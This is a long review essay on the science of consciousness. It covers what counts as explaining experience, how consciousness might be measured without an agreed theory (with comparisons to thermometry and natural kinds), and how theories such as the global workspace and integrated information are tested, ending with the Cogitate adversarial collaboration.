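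When two targets appear in quick succession, people often miss the second, an effect called the attentional blink. According to global neuronal workspace theory, this happens because the first target occupies the workspace and keeps the second out. Schurger and Graziano accept this explanation but deny that it explains consciousness. They point out that blinking your eyes also affects what you see, and nobody thinks that an explanation of blinking is a theory of visual consciousness.

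One can reply that seeing the second target rather than missing it is a difference in experience, so whatever explains the difference explains something about consciousness. Most theories aim to explain such differences. According to Mudrik and colleagues, many address what separates processes that come with experience from those that do not, and fewer address what separates one experience from another. The comparison with eye-blinks resembles the objection about the banana and has the same answer. Closing the eyes removes all visual input, whereas the workspace is supposed to determine which of the signals already in the brain become conscious.

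The contrast between Newton and Einstein is also less sharp than Schurger and Graziano need it to be. Newton's law explained the tides and planetary orbits, but not attraction itself. Einstein explained attraction by the curvature of space-time, but his theory does not explain why mass and energy produce curvature. Whether a statement describes or explains therefore depends on the question it is used to answer. Schurger and Graziano took their definitions largely from a dictionary and chose not to enter the philosophical debate about explanation.

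Mckilliam thinks that philosophers of mind and philosophers of science expect different things from an explanation. Philosophers of mind usually want to see that the facts about consciousness follow logically from more basic facts, so that the mystery goes away. Philosophers of science are usually content if a model tracks what causes what and lets people predict and control the phenomenon. They also distrust the feeling of having understood. In Mckilliam's example, a four-year-old is told that snowflakes have six sides because of the angle between the hydrogen atoms in a water molecule. This doesn't help her understand, but she might be satisfied with the false explanation that elves make snowflakes and like the number six.

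If prediction and control are enough for an explanation, the workspace theory could explain consciousness even if people still found consciousness mysterious. Mckilliam does not claim that this solves the hard problem. It remains strange that facts about experience do not seem to follow from facts about the brain, when facts about snowflakes do seem to follow from facts about molecules.

### Explaining the belief in experience

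Schurger and Graziano think that Graziano's own attention schema theory does meet their standard. Attention is a physical process in which the brain boosts some signals at the expense of others. To control it, the brain builds a simplified model of it, much as it keeps a model of the body to control movement. The model leaves out the neurons and signals, so people who consult it conclude that something non-physical inside them takes hold of objects and vividly knows them. Someone looking at a tomato has information about its colour and a sketchy model of attending to it, and together these lead to the belief that there is an experience of red. In support, Graziano cites experiments in which people who attended to things without being aware of them lost the ability to control that attention.

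The theory changes what has to be explained, from the experience of red to the belief that one has it. Schurger and Graziano defend this with a story about ancient scholars who wonder how the sun goes out in the west every evening and relights in the east every morning. One scholar proposes that the earth turns. He is right and their question was a bad one, though the others could accuse him of dodging it.

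A critic can accept attention schema theory's account but reject the comparison with a sunset. The earth's rotation fully explains why the sun appears to go down, but a theory of consciousness must also explain the appearance itself, such as why a tomato appears red to anyone. *A neuroscientific hypothesis on the physical nature of consciousness* accordingly lists attention schema theory among the proposals that identify consciousness with something in the brain without showing why it is felt.

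The theory can still be useful to people who disagree with its account of experience. A later statement of the approach, *Illusionism Big and Small*, gives three tests for the real process behind people's claims to be conscious. The process must physically affect neural networks, it must broadly resemble the consciousness people describe, and it must almost always change when their descriptions change. Researchers can apply these tests without first settling whether those claims are true.

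### Where an explanation can start

Negro and colleagues compare strategies with different starting points. Many neuroscientists start with the brain and use reports, behaviour and recordings as evidence of what a person experiences. Some go further and say that the reports and the mechanisms behind them are all there is to explain. Starting with the brain lets researchers use ordinary scientific methods, but they face the problem of separating an experience from the processes involved in reporting it.

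Proponents of integrated information theory begin with experience. In the words of Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021), explanations must be objective, but "the thing to be explained is its subjective structure". They proceed in three steps:

1. **Axioms.** They list the properties that they take every experience to have.
2. **Postulates.** They translate each property into a requirement on physical systems. Since experience is unified, for instance, the system's causal powers must form a whole that does not reduce to its parts.
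3. **Identity.** They propose that every property of an experience corresponds to a property of the cause-effect structure of a system that meets the requirements.

Integrated information theory identifies an experience with a causal structure. Its proponents have developed this idea furthest for the feeling that space is extended, which they trace to networks of neurons arranged like a grid. On their account, a grid and a differently arranged network could make an eye fixate equally well, but only the grid would come with an experience of space. An explanation of red would similarly describe a causal structure that matched the way red looks. This strategy promises more than the others because it would explain why an experience has the character it has. But it depends on the theory's axioms and on the identity between experience and causal structure, which is hard to check when two systems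 behave alike.

Hohwy and Seth proposed a middle way. They start with a general theory of how the brain works, which need not be a theory of consciousness, and ask which features of experience, identified by careful description, it can explain. Predictive processing, which treats the brain as a predictor, is an obvious candidate for the general theory. For example, a tomato looks much the same red at noon and under a kitchen lamp, although the light reaching the eye is different. A brain that predicted how lighting changes the light a surface reflects could allow for the lamp and keep the perceived colour stable.

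A digital camera can also correct for the lighting, but hardly anyone thinks it sees red. The middle way therefore assumes that there is experience and explains its features. Negro and colleagues say it is still unclear whether this approach can produce a full theory of consciousness. One advantage is that evidence from the rest of neuroscience can support or undermine its starting point.

### Whether the explanation has to be mechanistic

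Signorelli, Cea and Prentner (2026), in *We need to explain subjective experience*, agree with integrated information theorists that science should explain subjective experience. They doubt that a physical mechanism is the right thing to explain it with, and they use integrated information theory to show why. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The theory's proponents hold that experience is what fundamentally exists. Physical things exist only in a derivative sense, as what a conscious observer can observe and manipulate.
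2. They also explain experience by the cause-effect structure of a physical system.
3. In a good explanation of this type, what does the explaining is at least as fundamental as what it explains. The height of the flagpole explains the shadow, and H2O reveals what water really is.
4. So the theory explains what is fundamental by what is derivative, which is the wrong way round.

Signorelli and colleagues compare the theory to a Penrose triangle, a drawing in which each corner looks possible but the whole figure could not exist. They suggest that its proponents could reverse the direction of explanation and explain the brain's wiring by the structure of experience, so that the experience of space would explain why the neurons form a grid. Alternatively, proponents could drop the claims about what is fundamental and look for a different kind of explanation.

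The third step is the most open to challenge. Proponents can say that a flagpole and its shadow are two things, whereas experience and cause-effect structure are one thing under two descriptions, so neither is more fundamental. Signorelli and colleagues answer that in every familiar identity, such as lightning and electrical discharge, we learn more about what the thing is from the scientific description. If integrated information theory followed that pattern, we would learn what experience really is from the cause-effect structure, but its proponents say the reverse. This seems right as a criticism of the theory. But it depends on the first step, and few other neuroscientists believe that experience is more fundamental than neurons, so the argument gives the rest no reason to abandon mechanisms.

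The case against mechanisms then has to rest on other kinds of explanation, such as mathematical explanation. The city of Königsberg had seven bridges connecting four areas of land, and people wondered whether they could cross each bridge exactly once in a single walk. Euler proved that they could not. Whenever a walker passes through an area, they use one bridge to enter and another to leave, so any area other than the start or end of the walk needs an even number of bridges. All four areas had an odd number. The proof explains why everyone failed, and it contains no causal claims.

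Signorelli and colleagues hope for similar results about experience. They also suggest explaining consciousness by the rules that make it possible, as one might explain football, or by the way the whole constrains its parts, as biologists explain an organism. To find the rules, they want researchers to interview many people carefully about their experience and look for what the accounts have in common. Integrated information theory instead relies on axioms that a few theorists found by introspection.

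These explanations would cover some things that mechanisms do not. Someone might prove, for example, that no exchange of red and green could preserve all the similarities among the colours people see. But such a proof would take it for granted that people see colours, just as Euler took the bridges for granted. The rules of football don't explain why anyone is playing, and Signorelli and colleagues themselves write that the rules describe the game and that such an account is always partial. By Schurger and Graziano's standard, they have moved from one kind of description to another. By Mckilliam's, they risk losing the knowledge of what to change in the brain, which a doctor needs to bring a patient out of a coma. The biological version suffers least from this, since it works alongside mechanistic explanation and leaves room for asking what feelings contribute to an organism.

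### Whether science can explain experience at all

The cognitive scientist Bradley Love argues in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026) that it is a category error to look for a scientific explanation of experience, such as why red looks as it does. Love holds that science by its nature takes the third-person point of view, because anyone must be able to check its findings. Like Nagel, Love thinks experience is first-personal, and argues that no amount of third-person information adds up to a first-person view. Love concludes by the same reasoning that science can neither establish nor rule out that a machine is conscious.

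Love suggests testing claims about consciousness by replacing "consciousness" with "the Meaning of Life" and seeing whether they become absurd. "The Meaning of Life as Integrated Information" does, for example. Scientists can find out what people believe about the meaning of life, and when they find their lives meaningful, without finding out what it is. In the same way, Love thinks, they can properly study neural correlates of consciousness and how experience breaks down under anaesthesia without finding out what consciousness is.

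The test rules out too much, because "the neural correlates of the Meaning of Life" sounds just as silly, and Love regards research on neural correlates of consciousness as good science. The example of anaesthesia is also a bigger concession than it looks. If scientists can discover that a drug takes away experience, they can use third-person methods to discover facts about experience, and not only about what people say. They could go on to find out which changes in the brain take pain away and which turn red into orange.

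Love's argument also confuses having a point of view with knowing facts about it. Only the person with the toothache feels it, but a dentist can have excellent evidence that it hurts and can explain why it started and why the injection stopped it. The explanation doesn't have to make the dentist feel the pain. Love could answer that the evidence always depends on what the patient says, and that no biomarker can prove or disprove someone's pain. That seriously limits measurement, but it does not show that explanation is impossible, because scientists often infer things they cannot observe directly.

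A narrower claim about the hard problem survives. Third-person facts do not seem to entail that there is something it is like to see red, and Mckilliam accepts this. Love infers that nothing could ever bridge the gap, partly because Nagel tried to unite the first-person and third-person points of view and failed, but Nagel's failure is weak evidence about what later thinkers can do. Schurger and Graziano come close to Love's claim when they say that no scientific theory can explain consciousness as long as people define it as inaccessible from outside, but they conclude that the definition should change.

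Researchers can look for explanations that allow prediction and control without settling that dispute. But to predict when someone will see red, or whether a patient who cannot speak is in pain, they need a way to tell whether a prediction has come true. Mckilliam considers this the more urgent difficulty.

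## Measuring consciousness without an agreed theory

Some people who survive severe brain damage are awake at times but show no sign of being aware of their surroundings. Doctors call this unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, formerly the vegetative state. To find out whether such a patient is conscious, researchers sometimes record their brain activity while asking them to imagine playing tennis or walking through their home. Patients pass if their brain activity is similar to that of healthy people following the same instruction.

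Before relying on this test, researchers need to know how often it gives the wrong answer. A test is sensitive if it misses few conscious patients, and specific if it passes few unconscious ones. In *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (2024), Bayne, Seth and colleagues think the imagery test is highly specific in humans but less sensitive, since a conscious patient may not hear or understand the instruction. To validate a measure like this, researchers would already have to know which patients are conscious, which is what the measure is meant to find out.

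### Borrowing a measure from a theory

Researchers can derive a measure of consciousness from a theory, but anyone who rejects the theory can reject that reason for trusting the measure. Integrated information theory, for example, inspired a test in which researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and calculate how complex the electrical response is. Bayne and colleagues cite a count of at least 22 theories that researchers take seriously.

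Mckilliam adds that even a successful theory might not cover the difficult cases. Global workspace theorists try to explain why a person is conscious of one stimulus and not another, but have not specified what counts as a workspace in other animals. Information spreads widely through a garden snail's nervous system, but nobody knows whether it spreads in the way a workspace requires. By contrast, Björn Merker's theory ties consciousness to a midbrain-based model that combines an animal's surroundings with its bodily needs. This suggests that insects are probably conscious but doesn't settle whether people experience things they are not attending to.

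Choosing between theories is also hard without a measure. Suppose two theories disagree about whether a patient is conscious. With no independent way to check, each theorist will reasonably rely on the theory they already find most plausible, and both may become more confident. Mckilliam therefore expects theory testing to increase disagreement among researchers. Experiments that rival theorists design together might help, though such collaborations have a poor record of producing agreement in other sciences. The next generation might converge on one theory anyway, but perhaps only because its members had the same training and went to the same conferences.

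### How thermometry escaped a similar circle

Thermometer makers once faced much the same problem. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked thermometers by his own standard (quoted in NYU's *Inventing Temperature* lecture notes). An obvious remedy was to choose a fixed point, an event that always happens at the same temperature, such as the boiling of water. But nobody could check that water always boils at the same temperature without a reliable thermometer.

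The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang calls the way out epistemic iteration. Researchers start from an imperfect position, learn what they can from it, and use the results to correct the starting point. In simplified form, the steps were these:

1. **Touch.** People judged heat and cold by feel. This was crude, but good enough to tell boiling water from ice.
2. **A rough instrument.** Experimenters noticed that liquids expanded when they felt hotter. The best explanation was that one thing, temperature, caused both the sensation and the expansion. They could then use a tube of liquid without a scale, called a thermoscope, to tell which of two things was hotter.
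3. **Correction.** If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The thermoscope gives one reading. People accepted it over their own sensations because it agreed with touch in ordinary cases and explained the exceptions.
4. **Numbers.** Makers marked the instruments at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the space between. They also had to find out under which conditions those points were steady.
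5. **Further correction.** Thermometers with different liquids still disagreed. According to the NYU notes, when a mercury thermometer shows 50 degrees, one filled with alcohol shows 44 and one filled with water shows 26.

Finding out which liquid expanded evenly required already knowing the true temperature, so the circle reappeared at the fifth step. The modern answer comes from theory. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that the behaviour of an ideal gas has a simple linear relation to absolute temperature, which makes gas thermometers the better approximation. By then, measurements from imperfect instruments supported the theory. The reasoning was still circular in a sense, but each round started from better instruments and theories than the last.

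### From data to phenomena

Reports of experience could play the part in measuring consciousness that touch played in measuring temperature. But researchers cannot observe another person's experience, so a report is useful only if they can infer the experience from it.

Such inferences are common in science. Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, distinguished data, the records that scientists collect, from phenomena, the stable features of the world that they infer from those records. Repeated measurements of the melting point of lead give slightly different thermometer readings. The readings are data, and the melting point is the phenomenon. Negro and colleagues use the discovery of the electron as their comparison. In that case, the places where the cathode rays struck were the data, and the bending of the rays was the phenomenon. The places depended on the particular tube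 and plate, but other laboratories could reproduce the bending, and physicists inferred the unseen electrons from the bending.

In a study of consciousness, the data might be button presses. A researcher infers a regularity from them, such as the attentional blink, and then infers from that regularity that people did not experience the second target.

The objection to this comparison is that datum and phenomenon are the same thing in experience, since a person with toothache doesn't infer the pain from a record. Accordingly, Chalmers, in *How Can We Construct a Science of Consciousness?*, treats first-person data about experience as separate from third-person data about behaviour and the brain.

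The objection is plausible for the person with the toothache, but a dentist has to go by what the patient says and does. People may also describe their own experience wrongly. When people who report mental imagery imagine something, it influences which of two competing pictures they then see first and affects the size of their pupils. Frightening stories also frighten them more than they frighten people who report no imagery. Mckilliam suggests that if someone claimed vivid imagery but showed none of these effects, the best explanation might be that the claim was unreliable. A defender of first-person data can reply that only the description was wrong. But the defender then concedes that the description differs from the experience, and descriptions are what researchers can share.

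### The natural kind method

A natural kind is a group whose members share properties because of a common underlying nature or mechanism. In *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*, Bayne and Shea use hepatitis to show how scientists find one. Doctors once diagnosed hepatitis from symptoms such as jaundice and fever. They then noticed that one variety spread in outbreaks, while another took longer to appear and turned out to be related to blood transfusions. Researchers looked for the cause of each pattern and found different viruses. Doctors now test for the viruses and rely on the test when it conflicts with the symptoms.

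Shea (2012), in *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind*, set out how to apply this to consciousness, and later work with Bayne and others extended it:

1. **Start from ordinary evidence in humans.** This includes verbal reports, deliberate responses such as button presses, the use of information in planning, and later conscious memory. Any of it may turn out to be misleading.
2. **Collect other properties that go with it.** In one task, researchers briefly show people a word such as "frigid" and then ask them to complete "fri" with any other word. People who consciously saw "frigid" can avoid it. If a mask stops them from seeing it consciously, they tend to give "frigid" as their answer.
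3. **Look for clusters.** Shea counts properties as a cluster if they occur together more often than chance and if observing some of them allows one to predict others.
4. **Explain the cluster.** If a single mechanism produces it, that mechanism is a candidate for the natural kind.
5. **Revise the starting evidence.** Researchers give less weight to signs that fit the cluster badly, possibly including some reports.
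6. **Extend the tests to new cases.** Bayne and colleagues would begin with people who can report, move on to groups close to them, such as infants or sedated adults, and only later try very different systems. The results at each level change how much researchers trust the tests at every level, including the first.

Shea wanted to find out whether phenomenal consciousness can occur without access. If every sign belonged to one cluster, that would be evidence that the two always go together. There might instead be two clusters, one produced by local activity in sensory areas and the other by broadcasting information across the brain. If a person then showed only the local cluster, that would be some evidence of experience without access, but not conclusive evidence, because the local activity might be an unconscious stage that normally leads to experience.

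One might think that a test can never overrule the evidence that researchers used to develop it. Shea shows that this is wrong, and an invented example makes the point clear. Suppose 1,000 perceptual episodes divide up as follows:

| Access | New tests | Episodes | Conscious episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Pass | 480 | 475 |
| Yes | Fail | 20 | 4 |
| No | Pass | 20 | 16 |
| No | Fail | 480 | 5 |

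Access gives the right answer here in 958 of 1,000 cases, and the new tests give it in 982. The two conflict in 40 cases, and the tests are right in 32 of those. A researcher can therefore rely on access in general and still trust the tests when the two conflict.

Nobody can observe the last column, so researchers have to infer it from the clustering, and an early mistake could distort the inference. Suppose Sperling's observers did experience the letters they never reported. A researcher who classified those letters as unseen would find the same local activity in "conscious" and "unconscious" cases, and would wrongly dismiss it as irrelevant to consciousness. To address this, Shea proposes collecting many kinds of evidence so that the method doesn't depend on one comparison.

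Another worry is that a method that starts with humans will find only the human form of consciousness. Bayne and Shea reply that people ordinarily encounter nitrogen only as a gas, but once chemists understood what made it nitrogen, they could see that it would become liquid at low temperatures. Similarly, if researchers understood why the signs of consciousness cluster in humans, they could work out which signs a conscious octopus might lack. This works only if there is something general to find, so *How to discover the natural kind of consciousness under population shifts* raises the prior question of whether any cluster supports predictions across systems as different as humans, other animals and machines.

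### Trace conditioning as a test case

One proposed marker of consciousness comes from research on blinking. An experimenter sounds a tone and then directs a puff of air at the participant's eye. After enough repetitions, the participant blinks at the tone. In delay conditioning, the tone is still sounding when the puff arrives. In trace conditioning, the tone stops shortly before the puff arrives.

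In 1998 the neuroscientists Robert Clark and Larry Squire compared the two procedures, using gaps of half a second to one second. According to *A neural model of normal and abnormal learning and memory consolidation*, patients with amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampus learned delay conditioning at a normal rate but failed to learn trace conditioning. Healthy volunteers learned trace conditioning only if they could report that the tone predicted the puff, but their success at delay conditioning didn't depend on this.

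Trace conditioning fits the second step of the natural kind method because it is a simple ability that goes with reports of awareness and that researchers can look for in creatures that cannot talk. Honey bees can learn by trace conditioning with smells, and some researchers have concluded that bees are conscious.

These results call for caution. The volunteers all heard the tone but differed in whether they knew how it was related to the puff, so the experiment links trace conditioning to knowledge that people can report, which is closer to access than to phenomenal consciousness. The contrast with delay conditioning is also less clear than it first seemed. *In the Blink of an Eye* describes a criticism by the psychologists Lovibond and Shanks, who argued that studies of unaware delay conditioning had used poor measures of awareness. According to *Learning and Timing of Voluntary Blink Responses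 Match Eyeblink Conditioning*, people who understand the connection between tone and puff do better at ordinary eyeblink conditioning too.

Trace conditioning also seems to occur when people are unlikely to be conscious of the stimuli. *Fishnition* mentions successful learning with masked cues and in patients in a vegetative state, and *Pain anticipation is a new behavioural sign of minimally conscious state* mentions reports of it under anaesthesia and during sleep. These findings may show that trace conditioning doesn't require consciousness. But some of the patients may have been misdiagnosed, and trace conditioning may have correctly indicated that they were conscious. In one study of patients with disorders of consciousness, the amount of trace conditioning was a good indicator of recovery, which gives some support to using it as a marker of consciousness.

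Bayne and colleagues recommend asking which error is more likely, given how each test has performed in this group and similar ones. The evidence so far suggests giving trace conditioning some weight, but not much on its own.

### Birch's marker approach

The philosopher Jonathan Birch developed a closely related approach for invertebrates in *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (2022). It relies on one modest assumption, the facilitation hypothesis, which holds that conscious perception of a stimulus aids a cluster of abilities related to that stimulus more than unconscious perception does. Researchers first identify these abilities in humans, then look for them in other animals. They also check whether the abilities appear and disappear together, because an animal might have each for an unrelated reason.

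Suppose fish can learn by trace conditioning and can quickly notice when a learned rule has been reversed. If masking the stimuli abolished both abilities in fish, as it does in humans, but left simpler learning intact, a common mechanism would explain this better than coincidence. However, according to *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, even cats without a midbrain or forebrain could slowly learn which of two tones predicted a shock, and could learn the reverse when the experimenters switched the tones. Reversal learning would therefore be a useful marker only if it were fast.

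Birch's approach is not entirely neutral, because it rules out the views that conscious perception makes no difference to cognition and that it makes a difference only to verbal reports. The first view has trouble explaining why people can report what they perceive consciously but not what they perceive unconsciously. The second is harder to dismiss, since being able to tell others what one sees could be valuable on its own. Looking for a cluster in humans is one way to test it. Some researchers also use markers to argue about when consciousness evolved, which requires further assumptions.

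Brown, Paul and Birch disagree with Bayne and colleagues, at least in emphasis, about which subjects to study after healthy adults. Bayne and colleagues think difficult human cases are a promising place to start, while Brown, Paul and Birch argue for studying animals in *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*. Bayne, Fleming and colleagues (2024) replied that they agreed researchers should study animals and were unsure how far the two positions differed.

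### Different starting points

Mckilliam (2024), in *Natural kind reasoning in consciousness science*, presented the natural kind method as an alternative to theory testing, but later pointed out a weakness in it. Researchers studying temperature had only one thing to find, so their starting point hardly mattered. It may matter more for consciousness, because there may be several related things to find, such as global availability, self-monitoring and perceptual processing.

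Mckilliam borrows Chang's comparison of iteration with Newton's method for finding where a curve crosses the horizontal axis. One guesses a value x, follows the curve's tangent at that point to the axis, and takes the place where it lands as the next guess. The new guess is x − f(x)/f′(x), where f′(x) is the slope of the curve at x. The curve f(x) = x² − 4 crosses the axis at 2 and −2. A first guess of 3 leads to about 2.17, then about 2.01, and so on towards 2, while a first guess of −3 leads in the same way to −2. Two people who start from these different guesses can therefore both follow the method correctly and become more and more precise about different answers.

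Blindsight shows how this could happen with consciousness. Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau trust the patients' reports of seeing nothing and conclude that their correct guesses come from unconscious perception. Ian Phillips argues that the patients have poor but conscious vision and are cautious about saying so. A researcher who starts with Michel and Lau's view may arrive at a cluster centred on availability and self-monitoring, while one who starts with Phillips's may arrive at one centred on perception.

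Bayne and Shea are more optimistic. Most researchers agree that reports, deliberate action and memory are signs of consciousness, and the method soon adds many others, so groups that start with different lists may still converge. Bayne and Shea admit that this is not guaranteed. Mckilliam's worry seems justified, because the disagreement over blindsight concerns one of the most studied cases in the field, but only further work could show whether the groups diverge.

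### Whether there is one thing to measure

The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine draws a more radical conclusion, that scientists should stop using consciousness as a scientific concept. Wiese's *Toward a Mature Science of Consciousness* (2018) quotes Irvine as writing that "depending on what and how you measure, you get different answers". Measures of the same thing should agree better as they improve. On Irvine's view, measures of consciousness do not, probably because researchers are studying several different phenomena under one name. Scientists should then study those phenomena separately.

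Disagreement between measures doesn't by itself justify abandoning the concept of consciousness. Physicists kept the concept of temperature even though their mercury and alcohol thermometers gave different readings. But those thermometers showed the same bath as the hotter of two, and differed only in how much hotter. Measures of consciousness can disagree about whether a person sees anything at all, which is a more serious conflict.

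Even so, scientists might divide the concept instead of dropping it, as doctors did with hepatitis. Stanislas Dehaene, Lau and Sid Kouider proposed replacing the question of whether something is conscious with questions about global availability and self-monitoring, which are easier to measure. Bayne and Shea object that unless the replacements account for everything people were asking about, scientists will have changed the subject. Irvine's argument gives a reason to expect that the natural kind method will find no cluster worth calling consciousness, but it would be much stronger if researchers had followed the method for some time and found none.

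Majid Davoody Beni accepts much of the worry about divergence and raises a further objection to Mckilliam's 2024 proposal. Davoody Beni (2026) argues in *The flawed logic of theory-free natural kind reasoning* that the method cannot be neutral between theories, because it relies on choosing the best explanation of a cluster, and that choice requires background theories. This is a fair criticism of any claim to complete neutrality, but it is less damaging to Birch's version, which openly makes a small theoretical assumption.

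Davoody Beni's *Kinds Without Structure Are Blind; Structure Without Kinds Is Empty* (2026) proposes adding structural realism to the method. Structural realists hold that scientists should be most confident about the relations that their theories describe. For instance, physicists kept Fresnel's equations for the reflection of light after they gave up the ether in which he thought light travelled. Consciousness researchers could look for relations that stay the same across rival theories, using predictive processing as a common mathematical language. This might show that two groups with different clusters had found parts of the same pattern. But predictive processing is supposed to describe the brain in general, including unconscious processes, so a pattern common to all the theories might not be specific to consciousness, and researchers would still need a measure of consciousness to find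 out.

Ludwig (2025), in *Against the Search for a General Theory of Consciousness*, would keep the markers and give up looking for a single theory behind them. A general theory has to identify features that are unique to consciousness and that together cover every possible case. Ludwig compares this with identifying a dwarf carnation by its particular arrangement of petals rather than by photosynthesis, which other flowers share. The leading theories may each have found a feature that only conscious states have, but Ludwig argues that none of these features is present in all conscious states. Infants, for example, get used to a colour they have seen repeatedly, which suggests that they experience it, although the information does not seem to reach a global workspace. Ludwig also doubts that the theories could be combined, because it would be unclear when to stop adding new ones.

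The infant example works only for someone who trusts getting used to a colour as a marker of consciousness more than they trust the workspace theory. A workspace theorist can say that the infants process colour unconsciously. Ludwig also has to explain why the various markers all indicate consciousness, and a common mechanism is the most natural explanation.

Doctors can manage without an agreed theory of consciousness for a while. A doctor deciding whether to give an unresponsive patient painkillers can weigh several imperfect markers of consciousness, much as doctors once diagnosed hepatitis from jaundice and fever. But doctors could test blood for a hepatitis virus only because others had gone on to ask why those symptoms occurred together.

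## From theories to tests

A theory of consciousness is a claim about what makes a state conscious, but experiments produce button presses, scans and voltage traces. To connect the two, researchers have to add assumptions that are not part of the theory. When a prediction fails, either the theory or one of these assumptions may be wrong, and researchers often disagree about which.

### From the workspace theory to a brain wave

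It takes four steps to get from global neuronal workspace theory to a prediction about the attentional blink, in which people miss the second of two targets:

1. **Core claim.** A content is conscious when a network of neurons broadcasts it widely across the brain.
2. **Auxiliary hypotheses.** These are the extra assumptions that connect the core claim to something testable, for instance that the workspace holds one content at a time and relies heavily on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.
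3. **Model.** This is a simplified version of the system, definite enough to simulate on a computer.
4. **Measurement.** The theorist assumes that a particular recording, such as a wave in the electrical activity at the scalp, will reveal the process in the model.

Stanislas Dehaene, Claire Sergent and Jean-Pierre Changeux built such a model in 2003, and Sergent's doctoral thesis, *Dynamique de l'accès à la conscience* (2005), reprints their paper. Each simulated neuron fires when its voltage rises above −48 millivolts. Its voltage then drops to −80 millivolts and the neuron rests for four milliseconds. The neurons form four stages of processing, A to D. In stages A and B, separate groups of neurons handle the two targets. In stages C and D, which stand for higher areas of the cortex, the neurons for each target inhibit those for the other.

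When activity from the first target reaches the higher stages, those stages send signals back down, and this loop sustains the activity for a while. Maia and Cleeremans (2005) explain in *Consciousness: converging insights from connectionist modeling and neuroscience* that a second target arriving during this time has to compete with the remaining activity from the first. It gets through stages A and B but fades at C and D. A second target that arrives later can start its own loop.

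Activity in the model either becomes strong enough to sustain itself or dies away, so Dehaene and colleagues predicted that people would see the second target completely or not at all. Sergent and Dehaene tested this by asking ten people to rate how visible the second target was on a 21-point scale. When the targets were about a quarter of a second apart, the average rating was 51.5%, because the ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale and not because people saw the target dimly. A mixture of the ratings people gave when there was no target and when it was easy to see accounted for more than 91% of the variation.

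In another experiment, ratings rose gradually when the researchers showed a masked word for longer, so people were willing to use the middle of the scale. The gradual rise also suggests that visibility is not all-or-none under every condition, although Sergent mentions a later masking study that did find a jump. Dehaene (2026) still presented the blink as evidence of all-or-none perception in a March 2026 lecture. But many systems that amplify their own activity have a sharp threshold, and recurrent processing theorists also expect one, so the blink result supports a family of theories and not the workspace theory in particular.

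Dehaene and colleagues also linked the model to the P300, a positive voltage at the scalp that peaks roughly 300 milliseconds or more after a stimulus. They wrote that the long-lasting global activity in their model "presumably" generates it. Previous studies had found that a missed second target still produces several earlier waves but no P300.

Suppose researchers found that people sometimes saw a target clearly without producing a P300. Negro and colleagues argue that this might count against the model and not the theory. The model includes sodium and potassium currents and particular values for the strength and speed of connections, and none of these follows from the claim that consciousness is global broadcasting. In a different model, the brain could still broadcast one target at a time, but the broadcast could have another electrical signature. Negro and colleagues borrow a comparison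 from the philosopher Roman Frigg. If we model gas molecules as billiard balls, we can infer the angle at which the molecules bounce off a wall, but not that they are coloured and numbered.

Maia and Cleeremans noticed a gap in the 2003 model that illustrates the same point. The model lacks sustained signals from the prefrontal cortex that favour one stimulus over another, although Dehaene's group included such signals in other models. If the model failed because of this omission, we would learn little about the workspace theory.

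This defence has limits, because if workspace theorists can give up the P300, then the sharp threshold, then the role of the prefrontal cortex, they may be left with a claim that no experiment could contradict. They can avoid this by saying in advance which features any workspace must have. Good evidence that people are conscious of contents that never leave the visual areas would count against almost every version of the theory, but gathering it requires a measure of consciousness that does not depend on access.

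### How researchers had been testing theories

For about two decades, researchers mostly tested theories one at a time. In *The ConTraSt database for analysing and comparing empirical studies of consciousness theories* (2022), Yaron, Melloni and colleagues analysed 412 experiments published between 2001 and 2019 whose authors had interpreted them in light of at least one of four theories (workspace, integrated information, recurrent processing and higher-order). Only 15% of the experiments challenged a theory, and only 7% tested the predictions of more than one. In 41%, the authors used a theory only to interpret results they already had.

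Yaron and colleagues then trained a computer program to guess which theory an experiment supported. They gave it information about the methods, such as whether participants had to report what they saw, but not the results. It guessed correctly about 80% of the time, compared with about 68% for guesses based only on how often each theory received support. They left higher-order theories out of this analysis because there were too few experiments.

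The most useful clue to which theory an experiment supported was whether it concerned states, such as sleep and anaesthesia, or contents, such as seeing a face. Of the experiments that supported integrated information theory, 79% were about states, while 73% of those that supported the workspace theory were about contents. When Yaron and colleagues analysed the two types separately, they found no strong sign that method predicted the outcome. So part of the effect may arise because the theorists are explaining different things, a possibility Mudrik and colleagues also raise. An experiment on anaesthesia and one on hidden faces could both be sound and support different theories without conflicting.

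The timing of brain activity is harder to explain in this way. Among experiments designed to test a theory, those supporting the workspace theory found the activity linked to consciousness at about 340 milliseconds after the stimulus on average, and those supporting recurrent processing theory found it at about 228 milliseconds. Each group of experiments found what its theory predicted. Lucia Melloni, one of the researchers behind the database, told Zimmer (2025) of the *New York Times*, "We are not incentivized to kill our own ideas." The psychologist Axel Cleeremans, in *Theory as adversarial collaboration*, commented that people naturally look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, whereas scientists are supposed to look for evidence against them.

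### The Cogitate experiment

In an adversarial collaboration, rival theorists design an experiment together and state their predictions in advance. Melloni and others formed the Cogitate Consortium to test the workspace and integrated information theories this way, and Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions*. The theorists agreed beforehand on what would count as passing or failing, and researchers who backed neither theory collected and analysed the data.

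The results appeared in *Nature* as Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The study had 256 participants:

- **Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), 120 people.** It tracks blood flow and shows well where activity occurs, but it is slow.
- **Magnetoencephalography (MEG), 102 people.** It records magnetic fields outside the head. Its timing is precise, but signals from one area can be mistaken for signals from another.
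- **Electrodes inside the skull, 34 people.** These were epilepsy patients whose doctors had already implanted the electrodes. The recordings are precise in both place and time, but they cover only parts of the brain.

The researchers used about a third of the fMRI and MEG data to refine their methods and based the published results on the rest, which came from 73 people for fMRI and 65 for MEG after exclusions.

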